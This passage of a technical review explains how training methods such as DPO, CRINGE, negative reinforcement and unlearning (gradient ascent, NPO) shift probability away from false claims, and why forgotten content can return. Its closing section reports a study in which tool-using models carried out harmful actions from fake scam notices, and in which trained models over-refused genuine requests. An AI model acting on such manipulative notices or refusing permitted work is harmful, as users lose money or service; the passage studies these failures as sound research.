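Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, their later words follow different text, so the upward and downward pushes act on different sets of logits. At each later position in the rejected answer, DPO applies the reverse of the next-token loss. It lowers the rejected token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The table shows one such step on the four answers, first against D, the least likely, and then against B, the most likely. The learning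 rate is 1 to make the changes easy to see.

| Answer | Probability before | After a push against D | After a push against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the false claim | 0.20 | 0.173 | 0.265 |
| B, the truth | 0.50 | 0.585 | 0.329 |
| C, another falsehood | 0.25 | 0.228 | 0.349 |
| D, a remaining answer | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.057 |

Pushing down D frees only 0.036 of probability, but B gains 0.085. The other 0.049 comes from A and C, whose logits also rise, but by so much less than B's that their probabilities fall. Pushing down B instead raises the probability of every other answer.

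As with the unlikelihood loss, squeezing helps in this example only because the most likely answer is true. But DPO can do more harm, because it keeps pushing down the rejected answer even when that answer is already unlikely, and the push weakens only as the gap between the two answers widens.

To test this account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the two answers, rephrased versions of them, answers to other questions and several other kinds of text all became less likely. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers rose under ordinary finetuning. This is good evidence that the probability went to tokens that were already the most likely.

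Ren and Sutherland address this by finetuning the model on both answers before DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer unlikely. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one finetuned only on the preferred answers, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The method may suit pairs in which both answers are reasonable and one is better, but if the rejected answer is a false claim, the method begins by training the model to state it.

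### Gentler penalties and better pairs

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the downward pressure by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the loss by a factor f between 0 and 1. With f at 0.75, the bracket in the earlier example is 3.6 if the preferred answer rises to 0.80 and 3.1 if it falls to 0.10, so the loss now favours the outcome the trainer wants. But 3.1 is still an improvement on the starting value of 0, so the change discourages the bad outcome without ruling it out.

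Yang and colleagues show that, compared with a step of DPO, a step of DPO-Shift usually makes the preferred answer more likely but also usually makes the model worse at separating the two answers. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, their formula predicted the first effect for 71% of pairs and the second for 82%. They recommend keeping f close to 1, which reduces separation only a little. With suitable settings, their models did better than models trained with DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

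Other proposals try to restrain the downward push. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and trains with a method that penalises such curvature. The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. Distinguishing them is useful because the "No" and "Never" experiments show that the preferred answer can also lose probability to answers that had been unlikely.

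Removing the penalty altogether might lose a useful effect. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of the DPO loss separately. The preferred half had most of the effect on data like the training set. Later in training, the rejected half began to affect the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data, which the paper suggests may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised finetuning.

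The choice of rejected answers also matters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, finds that squeezing arises when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that contributes little to the loss but still produces a large downward push. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do, and describes training a separate model to write plausible faulty reasoning. But Razin and colleagues' results suggest avoiding pairs in which the model represents the two answers too similarly. The best rejected answer is probably one that the model might well have given but that means something clearly different from the preferred one.

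### Contrasting a bad token with one the model favours

Trainers often know that an answer is bad without having a better one to pair with it. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, take the alternative from the model itself. For each token of a bad example, their method looks at the few tokens that the model considers likeliest at that position, leaves out the bad one, and draws one of the others at random according to their probabilities. If s⁻ is the bad token's logit and s⁺ is the logit of the token drawn, the loss is

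log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

This pushes the bad token down and the drawn token up by equal amounts. The push fades once the bad token is much less likely than the drawn token. Good examples still receive the ordinary next-token loss.

Suppose the method penalises A in the four-answer example and draws from the two most likely alternatives. Two times out of three, it draws B, the truth, lowering A's logit and raising B's by 0.29 each. Otherwise it draws C, another falsehood, and raises its logit by 0.44. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model can already suggest reasonable alternatives.

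They tested the loss on BlenderBot, a conversational model with 400 million parameters, using examples of toxic and contradictory replies. In an iterated version, the model wrote new replies, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the team retrained the model with these replies added. The figures are the share of replies that a classifier judged safe or consistent.

| Training | Safe replies to toxic prompts | Replies without contradictions |
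|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The model's ordinary conversation did not get worse. With either version of the loss, its replies overlapped slightly more with human replies than before.

In the safety test, the same classifier labelled the new training replies and judged the final ones, so the 99.9% result may overstate the improvement from iterating. Results were also strong when measured with a separate toxicity detector. The one-round model never trained on the classifier's labels for its own replies, so its lead over unlikelihood training is more reliable.

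Many of the safe replies avoid the subject. In one example, the model responds to an obscene message by saying it is sorry the user feels that way, asking whether they have any pets and mentioning a cat. Avoiding the subject is acceptable for toxic messages, but doing so in response to a false claim would leave the user misinformed.

### Training a model not to mention a subject

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) studies chatbots' tendency to mention a subject after being told to avoid it. Similarly, telling a person not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one. An operator might want a chatbot for applicants to British universities to avoid discussing American ones, for example, if it has no current information about them.

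The team used GPT-4 to suggest about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, and forbade one subject in each pair. Another model wrote conversations in which the chatbot starts with the permitted subject and brings up the forbidden one in its last reply. The same model then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. This produced 162,000 conversations, each with an original reply to reject and a rewritten one to prefer.

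Castricato and colleagues used these pairs to train two versions of OpenHermes, an open-weight chat model, with DPO. In training and in the main test, the system prompt named the subject to avoid. The test used pairs of subjects that did not appear in the training data. The conversations were likely to lead to the forbidden subject, and in some the user asked about it directly. The table shows how often each model mentioned that subject.

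| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

GPT-4 judged the replies, and it agreed with two human annotators on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 200.

Before DPO, the instruction didn't help either version of OpenHermes. The rate of mentions rose three points in the smaller version and didn't change in the larger one, which is only limited evidence that the instruction backfired. After DPO, the instruction cut mentions by about half, although the models still failed in roughly one conversation in six. Scores on general tests changed little. The larger model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.09, and the smaller model's rose from 5.19 to 5.28.

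Without the instruction, the trained models mentioned the subjects as often as before. The team intended this because they wanted operators to be able to choose the forbidden subject later. In training, the forbidden subject changed between conversations, so the models could do well only by using the instruction.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that preference pairs can teach a model to follow an instruction not to mention something. It doesn't show that they can make a model avoid a particular claim when there is no instruction. In one reply, the model avoids the subject by saying it is not an expert in photography, which shows how avoidance can conflict with honesty.

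### Penalising the model's own wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, so trainers don't need to prepare examples of wrong ones. For maths problems, the program can compare each result with the known solution. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of penalising wrong answers by training a model only on its wrong answers, which it learned to give less often.

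They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a broad set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder set of 30. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem.

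| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

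Penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO did. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, while rewarding right answers alone made the model solve fewer problems in 256 attempts than it did before training. On AIME, the differences in the last column amount to one or a few problems, so they are weak evidence about which method is best.

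Zhu and colleagues explain the result by analyzing the pushes on the logits. They find that a wrong token with probability p gets a downward push of p(1 − p), and every other token gets an upward push of p times its own probability. These are the pushes of the unlikelihood loss multiplied by 1 − p. The extra factor is close to zero when the model is almost certain of a word, so the push against that word is small. In the false cake sentence, it cuts the ratio between the pushes against "at" and "450" from 18 to about 2.

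The penalty also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of the other answers in proportion to how likely they already were. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines the model's existing knowledge rather than adding to it.

### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, are less optimistic about penalties. They argue that reinforcement learning also has a squeezing effect, in which penalties on unlikely answers move probability to the answer that is already most likely, so the model explores fewer solutions. Given 128 attempts per problem, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved fewer problems after GRPO training than before it on most of their tests.

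The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate a single update from the average over many. GRPO divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. This cancels a factor of p, so the push in the first update against a wrong token is 1 − p, as in DPO. An unlikely token therefore gets a large push whenever it appears in a wrong answer. But the model seldom writes unlikely tokens, so the average push over all its answers is p(1 − p). DPO on answers from people or other models lacks this protection, because the dataset can contain many answers that the model would almost never write. Ren and Sutherland likewise expect less squeezing when the rejected answers come from the model itself.

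Huo and colleagues' evidence that penalties are the cause is not strong. Their GRPO experiments combine rewards and penalties, while Zhu and colleagues separated the two and found that the rewards did most to narrow the model's answers. The proof in Huo and colleagues' appendix also has an error. They analyze a change that lowers only one token's logit and conclude that nearly all other tokens become less likely, but their formula implies that all the others become more likely. Squeezing requires the other logits to be pushed up unevenly, as Ren and Sutherland describe.

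A direct measurement in the paper is also inconclusive. If squeezing occurs, the most likely answer should become more probable, but on AIME 2024 its average log-probability rose only from −124.3 to −122.4 after GRPO. On AIME 2025, the paper reports the same value to seven decimal places for three different methods, which suggests a mistake.

As a remedy, *SPS* alternates reinforcement learning with short stages of ordinary training on a sample of the model's own answers, emphasizing the less likely ones. With 128 attempts per problem, models trained this way solved more problems than models trained with GRPO in 16 of 30 comparisons, the same number in 8 and fewer in 6. Accuracy on a single attempt was sometimes lower. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.4% after GRPO.

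The sampled answers include wrong ones, so this stage trains the model to repeat some of its mistakes, although with a learning rate a thousand times lower. That may be acceptable for the sake of variety in maths, where a program can check the results, but it would be a strange way to treat false claims. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis (2025), describes an alternative for GRPO that identifies which tokens in wrong answers would do harm if penalised and reduces the penalty on them. This improved average results on maths tests.

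Penalising a model's own answers has an advantage over training on warnings, because it never requires training the model to predict a false claim. The penalty applies only if the model makes the claim, and it acts on the wording the model used. But the method needs a reliable way to check answers, and the model has to be able to produce correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so it had correct solutions available when the wrong ones became less likely. A model that can't produce a correct answer may just replace one falsehood with another, as with the unlikelihood loss.

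## Unlearning methods and the removal of scientific claims

Developers may discover only after training that a model has learned something unwanted. For example, a journal might retract a paper years after its text went into the training data. Training a new model without the paper would be expensive, so researchers look for ways to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a finished model with a little further training, which they call unlearning. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep.

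### Reversing the next-token loss

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the next-token loss, −log p, for each token in the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers it. If we apply it to A, the false claim in the first section's example, it pushes each logit by the same amount as ordinary training but in the opposite direction. The last column shows the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

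| Answer | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the false claim | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.182 |
| B, the truth | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.517 |
| C, another falsehood | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.252 |
| D, a remaining answer | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.049 |

As with the unlikelihood loss, B gains the most only because it was already the most likely answer. But the push on A, −(1 − p), gets stronger as A becomes less likely. When A's probability has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes its logit down by 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the unlikelihood loss. The next-token loss also has no upper limit, so lowering A's probability always raises it further. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's logit would fall by nearly 100 over 1,000 steps, even though the model would have stopped answering A long before then.

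Gradient ascent also makes ordinary words less likely. In the earlier example, "Cakes bake best at 450°F", the model might give "at" a probability of 0.90 and "450" a probability of 0.05. Gradient ascent at first pushes hard against "450" (0.95) and gently against "at" (0.10), as a trainer would want. But each step makes "at" less likely, which strengthens the next push against it, until both words get nearly the full push.

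### Catastrophic collapse

In a real model, the same weights produce every answer, so continued training against one answer keeps changing all the others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 chat model forget facts about invented authors. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish. The team measured forgetting by comparing the model with one that had never read about the invented authors. Such a model still writes normal sentences, so even the measured forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied with no clear pattern.

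The team also proved that, in a much simpler model, its method moves the weights away from their starting point more slowly than gradient ascent does. The model is a logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under the team's method. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 therefore multiplies the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly doubles it under the team's method.

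### DPO without a preferred answer

Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss. An example in a forget set has an answer to reject but no answer to prefer, so Zhang and colleagues delete the preferred answer's term. Let r = π(y) / π_ref(y), the rejected answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. What remains of the DPO loss is −log σ(−β · log r), which equals log(1 + r^β). Multiplying by 2/β gives the NPO loss:

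(2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

Before training, r and W are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely than it was originally, W shrinks towards zero. If the answer has 20 tokens and each has become a third as likely, then with β at 0.1, r^β is 1/9 and W is 0.2. The weight shrinks faster when β is larger. If a one-token answer falls from 0.20 to 0.002, W is 0.02 when β is 1 but still 0.77 when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

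The most common addition to the method is a retain loss, the ordinary next-token loss on examples the model should remember. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token. That comparison can be a weakness, because NPO weakens its updates after the same relative fall in an answer's probability, whether it started at 0.9 or 0.001. *IMU* (2025) cites research that found this spreads the unlearning unevenly. Weighted gradient ascent instead uses the model's confidence to limit how strongly training lowers an answer's probability. According to *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), this reduces the damage but gives little control over how far the forgetting spreads or how the model responds afterwards.

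None of these losses includes a better answer to train towards, a limitation that *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) points out in NPO, so the replacement comes from the model itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tracked two small Llama models through NPO training and found that the updates kept moving them towards the answers they ended up giving, although the loss only specified what to avoid.

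### Forgetting invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions for each, that was also used in the work on loss masking. They finetuned Llama 2 on all the questions, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. For comparison, they finetuned another copy only on the authors that the first was supposed to remember.

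Forgetting was scored by comparing the probability each model assigned to wrong answers relative to a right one, with a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. Only the NPO methods reached this level when 5% of the authors had to be forgotten. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss reached it while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With the weight of the retain loss adjusted, this method could forget 90%. These were large improvements in 2024, but a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to detect a difference. This is more likely with fewer questions, and the 1% task had just 40.

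A model's answers after unlearning matter more when the removed claim is false. When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model trained with NPO and a retain loss wrote a fluent sentence with the wrong facts. This counts as success on TOFU, since a model that had never read about the author would also make something up. Someone using this method to remove a false claim would replace one falsehood with another. Training the model to reply "I don't know" avoided this, but the model then gave similar replies to commonsense questions.

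Later work found that NPO slows the collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) trained a model with NPO to forget 5% of the authors, and its score for general usefulness fell from 0.76 to 0.11 in ten passes through the data. Much of the trouble came from treating every word of an answer as unwanted. But the score still fell by 74% when they had ChatGPT pick out the words that carried the private information and applied NPO only to those. They suggest that NPO can make a word less probable by raising the logits of other words, which disturbs the model's predictions in general. Their alternative lowers the logits of the unwanted words directly and keeps the ordinary next-token loss on the rest. With this method, the model forgot roughly as well as it did with NPO and kept most of its usefulness.

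### Two sets of questions about the same claims

Invented authors are a convenient test because the model learns about them from only one small dataset. But a scientific claim may appear in the paper that made it, in later papers that cite it and in news reports. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests unlearning on such claims. It uses papers from Dolma, a public collection of text used to train the OLMo models. The papers fall into three groups, which are computer science papers, medical papers and papers that journals have since retracted.

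GPT-5 extracted up to five claims from each paper and wrote eight questions about each claim: two multiple-choice, two true-or-false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two on whether a given reason explains a given assertion. Paul and colleagues used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to check the questions and dropped claims with too few usable questions, which left 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine and 141 from retracted papers.

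They then divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. If training on one set removes a claim from the model, performance should also drop on the other set, whereas if training only suppresses answers to particular questions, performance on the other set should not change. They used additional questions to test whether the model retained other details from the original papers and claims from the papers those cited.

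The table shows how often answers about claims from retracted papers exactly matched the reference answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model and training | Set 1 | Set 2 | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, original | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
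| Gradient difference on set 1 | 44.6% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 58.9% |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 54.9% | 44.1% | 68.3% | 56.0% |
| NPO and retain loss on set 1 | 62.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| NPO and retain loss on set 2 | 85.6% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 84.6% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| Gradient difference on set 1 | 67.9% | 75.4% | 85.0% | 64.7% |
| Gradient difference on set 2 | 80.3% | 59.2% | 87.0% | 63.4% |
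| NPO and retain loss on set 1 | 33.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% | 51.1% |
| NPO and retain loss on set 2 | 44.4% | 1.8% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

Training OLMo with gradient difference on set 1 lowered its score on that set by 43 points, but its score on set 2 by only 6. The contrast was even sharper for computer science, where applying gradient difference to all the model's weights lowered the score on set 1 from 94.2% to 55.6%, but the score on set 2 only from 89.2% to 87.1%. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress the wording used in training and leave the claim itself in place.

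The third row of the table fits this conclusion less well. Training OLMo on set 2 lowered its score on set 1 by 33 points, and it got many more claims from the cited papers wrong. However, many of its wrong answers on set 1 were close to the right ones, and a looser score that gives credit for matching words fell by only 12 points. Paul and colleagues noticed a common error in which a model correctly judged both the assertion and the reason but denied that the reason explained the assertion. Exact-match scoring marks such an answer wrong, but the error doesn't show that the model has lost the claim.

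### Answering "false" to everything

The true-or-false questions about computer science seem to provide the clearest evidence that forgetting was tied to the wording of the questions, but the result may have another explanation. After gradient difference on set 1, OLMo got 68 of the 101 such questions in that set wrong, and none of the 101 in set 2. In the examples that Paul and colleagues publish, one of the two true-or-false questions about a claim states it and the other contradicts it, so the right answers are "true" and "false" respectively. If most of the questions that state a claim went into set 1 and most of those that contradict one went into set 2, a model could produce this result just by answering "false" more often, even though it would then be rejecting both the claim and its opposite.

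The difference between the two sets was smaller for the other kinds of question. The model got 51% of the assertion questions wrong in the trained set and 18% in the other. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the figures were 39% and 17%, and for multiple choice, 15% and 7%. So even in the trained set, the model could still pick most of the right answers from a list.

Multiple-choice answers did become less reliable in another test. Paul and colleagues took ten questions and put the four options in every possible order. The model chose correctly 95% of the time before unlearning and 48% afterwards, which is still about twice the rate expected from guessing. They also gave OLMo 50 open-ended questions, and the average loss on the expected answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59. Some of the forgetting therefore carried over to free writing, although the open-ended test had no comparison questions to separate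 forgetting from general damage.

A claim may be harder to remove the more widely it has spread. In most comparisons, papers that the model had partly forgotten in both sets had fewer citations than papers it had forgotten only in the trained set. Paul and colleagues suggest that a much-cited claim is stored more redundantly because it appears in many other texts the model was trained on. If so, the retracted findings that most misled other researchers would also be the hardest to remove.

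### When Llama lost both sets

Training Llama-3-8B with NPO and a retain loss had a very different effect. Training on set 1 of the retracted claims cut the model's score on that set from 84.6% to 33.1%, and its score on set 2 fell even further, from 76.2% to 12.8%. The same pattern appeared with the medical claims but not with the computer science claims. The forgetting had spread to other wordings, but MMLU scores also fell sharply, from 64.8% to 51.1% with the retracted claims and to as low as 43.2% with the medical ones. The score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, hardly changed.

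Very low scores are also a strange sign of forgetting, because guessing alone should get some answers right. After training on set 2 of the retracted claims, Llama answered only 1.8% of that set correctly. Many of the questions offered just two to four options, so random guessing would have scored much higher. Llama could still answer questions of this sort, since it got 96.3% right on other details from the same papers. To be wrong so consistently, it must have been using some information about which answer was right, or some cue in the question that revealed it, which looks more like what the first section calls avoidance than ignorance.

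The experiments covered models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and methods that change the loss. We can't tell from them how larger models would respond, or whether methods that directly target a model's internal representation of a claim would work better.

### Removing examples and removing an idea

People use "unlearning" for two different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on them. It reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

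For TOFU's invented authors, untraining the forget set and removing the knowledge are nearly the same goal, because the forget set contains all the training examples about those authors. For a scientific claim, the two goals can differ greatly. Even a model trained from scratch without the retracted paper might learn the claim from articles that cite it, so perfect untraining could leave the claim in place. Removing it would mean reproducing a model trained on neither the paper nor those articles, but the trainer has only a few sample questions to work out which other training examples to exclude. A method that does well on invented authors may therefore fail on scientific claims even if the earlier test was sound.

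A model might also answer correctly without having read about a claim, by reasoning from what it knows. Paul and colleagues argue that OLMo had learned the claims from Dolma, because its average loss was 0.24 on their questions and 3.88 on questions from papers published after Dolma was compiled. But they had checked their questions against what OLMo could answer, which would lower the first figure whether or not OLMo had learned the claims from Dolma.

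### Why forgetting is not disbelief

If unlearning worked perfectly, a model would lose every trace of a retracted finding. If a researcher then gave it a manuscript that relies on the finding and asked it to find problems, it would have no basis for objecting, because it would have no information about the finding or its retraction. Thelwall found that models already miss most retractions, and unlearning the paper would remove what little information they have about it.

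Forgetting a false claim may not stop the model from making it. The model could still guess a plausible falsehood, as Slocum and colleagues' original model often did when asked about events after its training data ended.

Tests that only check whether the old answer is gone can't detect these problems. *CURaTE* (2026) describes an attempt to unlearn false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can pass by giving a different false answer, so the comparison had to exclude methods that don't train towards a desired response. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, adds that a model that no longer gives the old answer may be making one up, or refusing to answer while keeping the knowledge. According to *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, training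 a model to say "I don't know" teaches it a new reply without removing the original knowledge.

Forgetting is a sensible goal for private information, such as a stranger's phone number, which nobody needs the model to discuss. It is much less suitable for false claims. To learn to reject a claim, a model has to remember it and learn what is wrong with it.

### The return of forgotten content

Developers and customers often finetune a model again after unlearning, which can bring back forgotten content even if the new data doesn't include it. In the *BLUR* (2025) experiments, every kind of harmless text partly reversed the unlearning, and text that overlapped more with the forgotten material reversed it more.

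Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute that the text's topic is the main factor in recovery. The earlier comparison used larger amounts of the more relevant text. When they trained on each kind of text for the same number of steps and recorded the strongest recovery, most of the difference disappeared. In one case, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text on the subject.

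They then made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tried two kinds of harmless finetuning. One used other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model had learned not to answer. The second kind brought back the forgotten names far more readily, even though the first kind could mention those names. The model couldn't have guessed the names of invented authors, so the information must still have been in its weights.

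Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answers, "The full name of the author is", and had less effect on the names. Once finetuning restored the opening, the model produced the names again. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a compatible explanation based on the kernel K from the first section. Training on a related text can affect answers that contain the forgotten knowledge more than other answers, and so make the forgotten knowledge more likely to appear again. The explanation covers only knowledge that a model acquired in finetuning.

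As a remedy, the team had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model had no single wording to suppress. After 50 steps of unlearning, harmless finetuning no longer brought the names back. The model also remembered the other authors better, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16, although both scores are low. Training a model to refuse left the knowledge even easier to recover than unlearning did. Paul and colleagues didn't test whether their claims came back after further training, but varied wording would be worth trying on them too, since a model that lost a claim in many wordings might also lose it in wordings it hadn't seen.

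It is hard to prove that unlearning has removed content permanently. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that recovering content tends to take fewer examples when the new data has the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who fails to recover something may simply have used the wrong format.

Forgotten content can return even without further training. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and *QUAIL* (2026) points out that this erases any change smaller than the rounding step. Gentle unlearning does less damage to a model's other abilities, but it makes smaller changes, which rounding is more likely to undo.

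## Training the reply to a falsehood

Unlearning tries to remove a false claim that a model has already learned. A trainer can instead put the claim in a user's message, where false claims often appear, and teach the model how to respond. The message might say that cakes bake best at 450°F, and the reply in the training data says that this is wrong and gives the right temperature. If x is the message and r is the reply, the loss is −log p(r | x), summed over the reply's tokens only. As with loss masking, the model reads the claim but isn't trained to predict it.

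The limits of masking a claim also apply here. The training prepares the model more directly for a user who brings up the rumour than for one who only asks about oven temperatures. Also, a reply that restates the claim puts it back into the loss.

### Declining to act on false notices

*Beyond Belief*, a study from October 2026, applied this method to models that can use tools to take actions such as submitting a form or sending a payment. Five models first rated the credibility of 196 fake notices from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice said. When a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it still complied 27 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by about one point but cut harmful actions by only five percentage points. Making a model more suspicious may therefore do little unless the training also changes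 how it acts.

The researchers trained two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on 498 short conversations. In each, the user shows the model a notice, lists four available actions and makes a request based on the notice. The notice is false in half the conversations, and the model learns to take no action and reply that the message "shows signs of being false or a scam" and that the user should verify it through an official channel. In the other half, the notice is genuine, and the model learns to carry out the request. In one false notice, a university announces a sudden two-week closure and tells students to reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. In its genuine counterpart, the university reminds students that they can register for a volunteer fair.

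A control model had the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The team trained each version three times and tested it on 204 real attacks (104 claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages) and 203 genuine requests. They ran the test with and without the credibility question, which the training conversations had not included.

| Model and test | Training | Harmful actions | Genuine requests carried out |
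|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | None | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| | False and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | None | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| | False and genuine notices | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | None | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| | False and genuine notices | 15.5% | 83.9% |
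| Gemma, no rating | None | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| | False and genuine notices | 43.8% | 99.0% |

Training on 249 refusals greatly reduced harmful actions on attacks the models had never seen, at least when the models rated the message first. The genuine half of the data isn't enough on its own, because the control showed that a model trained only on requests it should carry out becomes more willing to carry out bad ones. The paper measures the benefit against this control, but a developer would probably care more about the comparison with the untrained model, which shows smaller gains.

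Without the rating question, the protection was much weaker, and for Llama the three runs varied too much to rule out no effect. This is a serious limitation, since an assistant in ordinary use doesn't rate every message. The question may help because a low rating in the conversation makes the model more likely to refuse. Asking for a rating also made the untrained models act more safely, and reminding them of the rating they had given reduced harmful actions further.

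### The cost to genuine requests

When the test included the rating question, Gemma carried out 84% of genuine requests after training, down from 97.5% before, while Llama hardly changed. Without the question, both models carried out at least 99%, so Gemma was overly cautious only when prompted to consider credibility first. The paper doesn't report how the trained models rated genuine notices, so we can't tell directly whether they lost trust in genuine information.

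Adding warnings to the prompt also reduced the share of genuine requests the models completed. A message that combined a warning, an example of misinformation and a refutation cut the untrained Llama's harmful actions from 77.5% to 56.4%, but its completion of genuine requests fell from 97.5% to 91.1%. Adding the same message to the models trained on refusals cut harmful actions to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but Llama then completed only 76% of genuine requests and Gemma 72%. The researchers advise against combining the message with refusal training.

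### What a fixed refusal can teach

All 249 refusals use the same sentence. Once a refusal has begun, the model can soon predict the rest with near certainty, so most of what remains to learn is whether to act. The sentence doesn't specify which part of the notice is false or give the correct information. This trains avoidance, in the first section's terms, and a model could learn it without forming any new belief about the university's opening dates.

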